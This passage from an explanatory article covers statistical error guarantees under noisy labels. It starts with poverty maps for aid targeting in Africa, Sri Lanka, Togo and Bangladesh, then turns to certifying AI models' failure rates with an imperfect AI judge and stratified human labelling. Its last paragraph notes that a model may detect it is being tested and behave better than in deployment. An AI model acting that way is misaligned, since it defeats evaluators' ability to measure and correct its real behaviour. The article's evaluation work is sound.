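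With mean-reverting error, the 5 percent limit no longer protects some poor places. Average wealth in the African surveys is about 32 points. If the survey shrinks every distance from that average to 80 percent of its true size, a neighbourhood at 18 points gets a label of about 21. The method then counts it as not poor, so leaving it without aid does not count toward the limit. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) studies coverage separately for each class when calibration labels are wrong, and finds that practical corrections need assumptions about how the errors arise.

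Another weakness of SAFE is that it assumes a follow-up survey reveals whether a neighbourhood is eligible. It tends to select neighbourhoods near the line for these surveys, where a noisy average is most likely to fall on the wrong side. With a standard error of 3 points, a neighbourhood 3 points below the line has a 16 percent chance of appearing above it. Such mistakes increase the share of poor neighbourhoods left without aid, and the limit on that share doesn't account for them.

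The labels also measure assets, while many programmes aim to help people with low consumption. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) used phone and satellite data to find the poorest quarter of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative areas. Judged by an asset index from the census, their best model found 83 percent of these areas, compared with 45 percent for a ranking by night-time brightness. But when they compared the index with official consumption-based estimates for 331 larger areas, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest, so even a model that predicted the index perfectly would have missed eight. Algama and colleagues don't report how well their model finds areas with low consumption.

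Finally, the guarantee requires exchangeability, which often fails when officials apply a map to a new place or year. Pettersson and colleagues calibrated their ranges on old survey clusters with shifted locations, but their published map covers grid squares across the continent in 2021, so they don't claim that 90 percent of the map's ranges contain the true wealth. They recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region where officials plan to use the method.

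### Urban and rural errors

The limit on wrongly cleared places also applies to the average over all poor neighbourhoods. Suppose five-sixths of them are rural. If the method wrongly clears 3 percent of the rural ones and 15 percent of the urban ones, the overall rate is still 5 percent. Calibrating separately for rural and urban neighbourhoods could fix this, provided each group has enough labelled poor neighbourhoods, which for a 5 percent limit means at least 20.

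Satellite-based poverty maps tend to make different errors in towns and in the countryside. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, trained the same kind of model in ten countries, including Nigeria, India and the United States. The rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone, and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. In every country, the correlation was substantially lower within urban areas, rural areas or both than in the country as a whole. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from telling towns from countryside, which is easy to do from space and a good guide to wealth in most of these countries.

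They then simulated programmes that gave aid to the fifth of areas with the lowest predicted wealth. A national programme reached 54 to 71 percent of the areas that the survey ranked in the poorest fifth. Urban-only programmes reached 46 to 65 percent of their poorest fifth, and rural-only programmes reached 38 to 73 percent. An agency planning an urban programme could therefore overestimate how many of the poorest areas it would reach if it looked only at the national score.

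The errors also changed who received aid. The share going to rural areas was 1 to 5 percentage points too low in eight of the ten countries and 2 to 3 points too high in the other two, the Philippines and the United States. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock suggest that two kinds of error have opposite effects. Predictions are biased toward the average, so poor rural areas look richer than they are and lose aid. But a model that mostly recognizes buildings and roads also classifies poor urban areas as rich, which moves aid from towns to the countryside. The second error seems to have the larger effect in the Philippines and the United States, where urbanization predicts wealth less well.

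To check whether any inaccuracy in the wealth data would cause the same problem, they added random noise to the surveyed values, matching the average squared error of the satellite predictions. In most countries the noisy values overrated rural wealth even more than the satellite model did. In the Philippines and the United States, however, the noise shifted aid away from rural areas while the satellite model shifted it toward them, so the bias there comes from the satellite model.

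One remedy is to shift all urban predictions by one amount and all rural predictions by another, so that each group's average matches the survey. This often brought each group's share of aid closer to the correct share, but it can increase the error where the model's predictions already direct too much aid to rural areas. Setting a separate cut-off for each group worked more consistently. Both remedies need a reliable list of which areas are urban. They helped little when the researchers instead predicted which areas were urban from the satellite images, probably because the model had already used most of the information about urbanization in those images.

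More sophisticated models of geography may not solve the problem. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found that models in East Africa overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in richer, urban ones. Methods that let relationships vary by location improved overall accuracy but helped little in the areas where the models had done worst.

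### Phone-based targeting in Togo

Officials sometimes have to choose recipients before anyone can collect better data. In 2020, when Togo's government planned the rural cash transfers described earlier, it had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. It used a satellite-based map to choose the cantons and phone records to choose people within them. The budget covered 29 percent of the people in those cantons.

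*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* estimates that the phone model missed 53 percent of the people it was meant to find, the poorest 29 percent. Choosing at random would have missed about 70 percent, and the other methods available to the government would have missed 59 to 78 percent, so the model was the best available choice in those cantons.

These error rates were calculated against estimates of consumption, because interviewers couldn't measure consumption by phone. The researchers made the estimates from a short list of household characteristics, a method called a *proxy means test*, which captured about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. The phone model was also trained on these estimates, so it may have repeated some of their errors and looked more accurate than it was. A second evaluation avoided this problem by using measured consumption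 from an earlier survey. In a simulated nationwide programme, the phone model missed 50 percent of the poorest 29 percent, and a proxy means test based on a full survey missed 37 percent. In the same evaluation, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10 to 14 percent when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old.

Many eligible people never registered, so the model's errors could not affect them. About 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried eventually succeeded. At those rates, even a perfect model would have reached only about 29 percent of eligible people.

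*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), a later study in Bangladesh, compared phone records, proxy means tests and communities' rankings of their own households as ways to find households with low consumption. The proxy means test was clearly the most accurate, followed by phone records. But visiting every household is expensive, so phone records were the best value when the budget was small relative to the number of households to be screened. The researchers estimate that this would be true of up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes.

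### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

A developer who wants to certify a model has to show that its failure rate is below some limit. The worse mistake is to certify a model that is above the limit, just as an aid programme's worse mistake is to leave out the poor. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, design a test that should make this mistake no more than 5 percent of the time, even though an AI judge labels most of the outputs. It has four steps:

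1. People label a small sample of outputs. The testers use these labels to estimate the judge's true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$.
2. The testers calculate what share of outputs the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit $\ell$. This is $q = f + (t-f)\ell$, the Rogan–Gladen correction run in reverse.
3. They subtract a margin for chance, which gives the pass mark.
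4. The judge labels a large set of outputs, and the model passes if the flagged share is below the pass mark.

With $N$ judged outputs, and with $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ acceptable outputs among those that people labelled, the pass mark is

$$c = q - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \ell^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1} + (1-\ell)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

Suppose the limit is 5 percent. The testers use 10 failures and 190 acceptable outputs to estimate the judge's true-positive rate at 0.8 and its false-positive rate at 0.1, and the judge then labels 10,000 outputs. A model exactly at the limit would have 13.5 percent of its outputs flagged. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the margin is 3.6 points and a model passes only if less than 9.9 percent of its outputs are flagged. But the judge would wrongly flag about 10 percent of a flawless model's outputs, so that model would fail the test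 slightly more than half of the time.

Almost 90 percent of the variance under the square root comes from estimating the false-positive rate on only 190 acceptable outputs. Running the judge on a million outputs instead of 10,000 would raise the pass mark by less than 0.1 percentage points. If people labelled 1,900 acceptable outputs and the estimated rates stayed the same, the pass mark would rise to 11.9 percent, and a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would pass about 90 percent of the time.

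If the 200 labelled outputs were a random sample from the model under test, 10 failures would put its estimated failure rate at 5 percent, right at the limit. A much safer model would produce too few failures to measure the judge's true-positive rate. The testers could use failures from an older model, but then they would have to assume that the judge's true-positive rate is the same for both models.

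In this example the testers would do better to ignore the judge. If people label 200 random outputs from the new model, the testers can certify it when they find four or fewer failures, because a model at the 5 percent limit would pass this test less than 3 percent of the time. A model with a 1 percent failure rate would pass about 95 percent of the time, and a flawless model would always pass.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. If the failure limit is 5 percent and the true failure rate is 2.5 percent, a judge that catches 90 percent of failures must wrongly flag no more than about 1 percent of acceptable outputs. Otherwise, a safe model has a better chance of passing with people's labels alone. The condition gets harder to meet as the model gets safer, because failures become rarer while the judge's false alarm rate stays the same.

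Their experiments, which tested small language models on tasks such as recognizing toxic comments, agree with this theory. The method kept wrongful certifications to about 5 percent. It passed more safe models than direct human testing when the judge was good, and fewer when the judge was poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually passed more safe models than either. But no method came close to passing as many as a test given the judge's exact error rates, so most of the shortfall came from having to estimate those rates.

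The 5 percent guarantee is only approximate when labels are few, because the proof allows for an extra error that shrinks as the samples grow, and 10 failures is a small sample. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial methods instead. They also treat human labels as correct, so certification shows only that the model meets the limit by the raters' standard.

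### Rare failures

For serious harms, a developer may need to know whether a model fails at most once in a thousand outputs. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, and a judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable outputs. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8 percent, are correct.

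Correcting the flagged share doesn't work here. If the testers estimate the false-positive rate from 1,000 acceptable outputs, its standard error is 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure rate they want to measure. They would need about 110,000 labelled acceptable outputs to reduce the standard error to 0.03 points. If people can read that many outputs, they can count the failures directly and get a much more precise answer.

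Testers who calibrated a cut-off for the judge, as Pettersson and colleagues do for poor neighbourhoods, would again have too few known failures. To guarantee that the judge misses no more than 1 percent of failures, they would need at least 100. At this failure rate, they would have to read about 100,000 random outputs to find that many.

Reviewers can use their time better by reading all 1,089 flagged outputs. This removes the false alarms, so no one has to estimate the false-positive rate. But it finds only the failures the judge flagged. In this example, reviewers would report 0.09 percent, which is close to the true rate. If the judge flagged only 30 percent of this model's failures, they would report 0.03 percent and could not tell from the flagged outputs that this was too low.

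To check the unflagged outputs too, testers can use *stratified labelling*, the weighted sampling of flagged and unflagged outputs described earlier. The table compares the methods for the judge in this example. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, against a true rate of 0.1 percent.

| Method | Outputs people read | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1,000 acceptable ones, plus known failures | 0.35 |
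| Random sample | 2,089 | 0.07 |
| All flags and 1,000 unflagged outputs | 2,089 | 0.03 |
| All flags only | 1,089 | 0.01 |

Reading only the flagged outputs looks best because this judge misses few failures, but testers can't confirm that without reading unflagged outputs. Stratified labelling gives the right estimate on average, however many failures the judge misses, but it is a weak check when testers sample only 1,000 unflagged outputs. About nine times in ten, the sample would contain none of the ten missed failures. Otherwise it would usually contain one, which would count as about 99 failures and more than double the estimate.

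Finding no failures in the sample isn't very reassuring either. If people read 1,000 unflagged outputs and find none, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate among all unflagged outputs is below 0.3 percent. There could still be almost 300 missed failures, more than three times as many as the flags revealed. To show that the model's overall failure rate is below roughly 0.2 percent, people would have to read about 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures.

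If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, testers can divide the unflagged outputs by score and read more of those just below the threshold for a flag. This helps when the failures the judge misses score near that threshold. It doesn't help with disguised failures that get low scores, because they are scattered among tens of thousands of other low-scoring outputs.

Human mistakes also affect the two methods differently. If raters wrongly mark 0.5 percent of acceptable outputs as failures, they add about five false reports to the 90 real ones among the flagged outputs. They also add about five in the unflagged sample, where each report represents 99 outputs. Those five raise the estimated failure rate by about 0.5 percentage points, which is five times the true rate. A second, slower reading of every reported failure would remove most of these mistakes with little extra work. Failures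 that the raters wrongly accept are much harder to find, because someone would have to reread every output they passed.

Both methods count only the failures that occur in the test. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment, and some failures may occur only on kinds of requests that the test omits. Labelling more of the test outputs would not reveal either problem.
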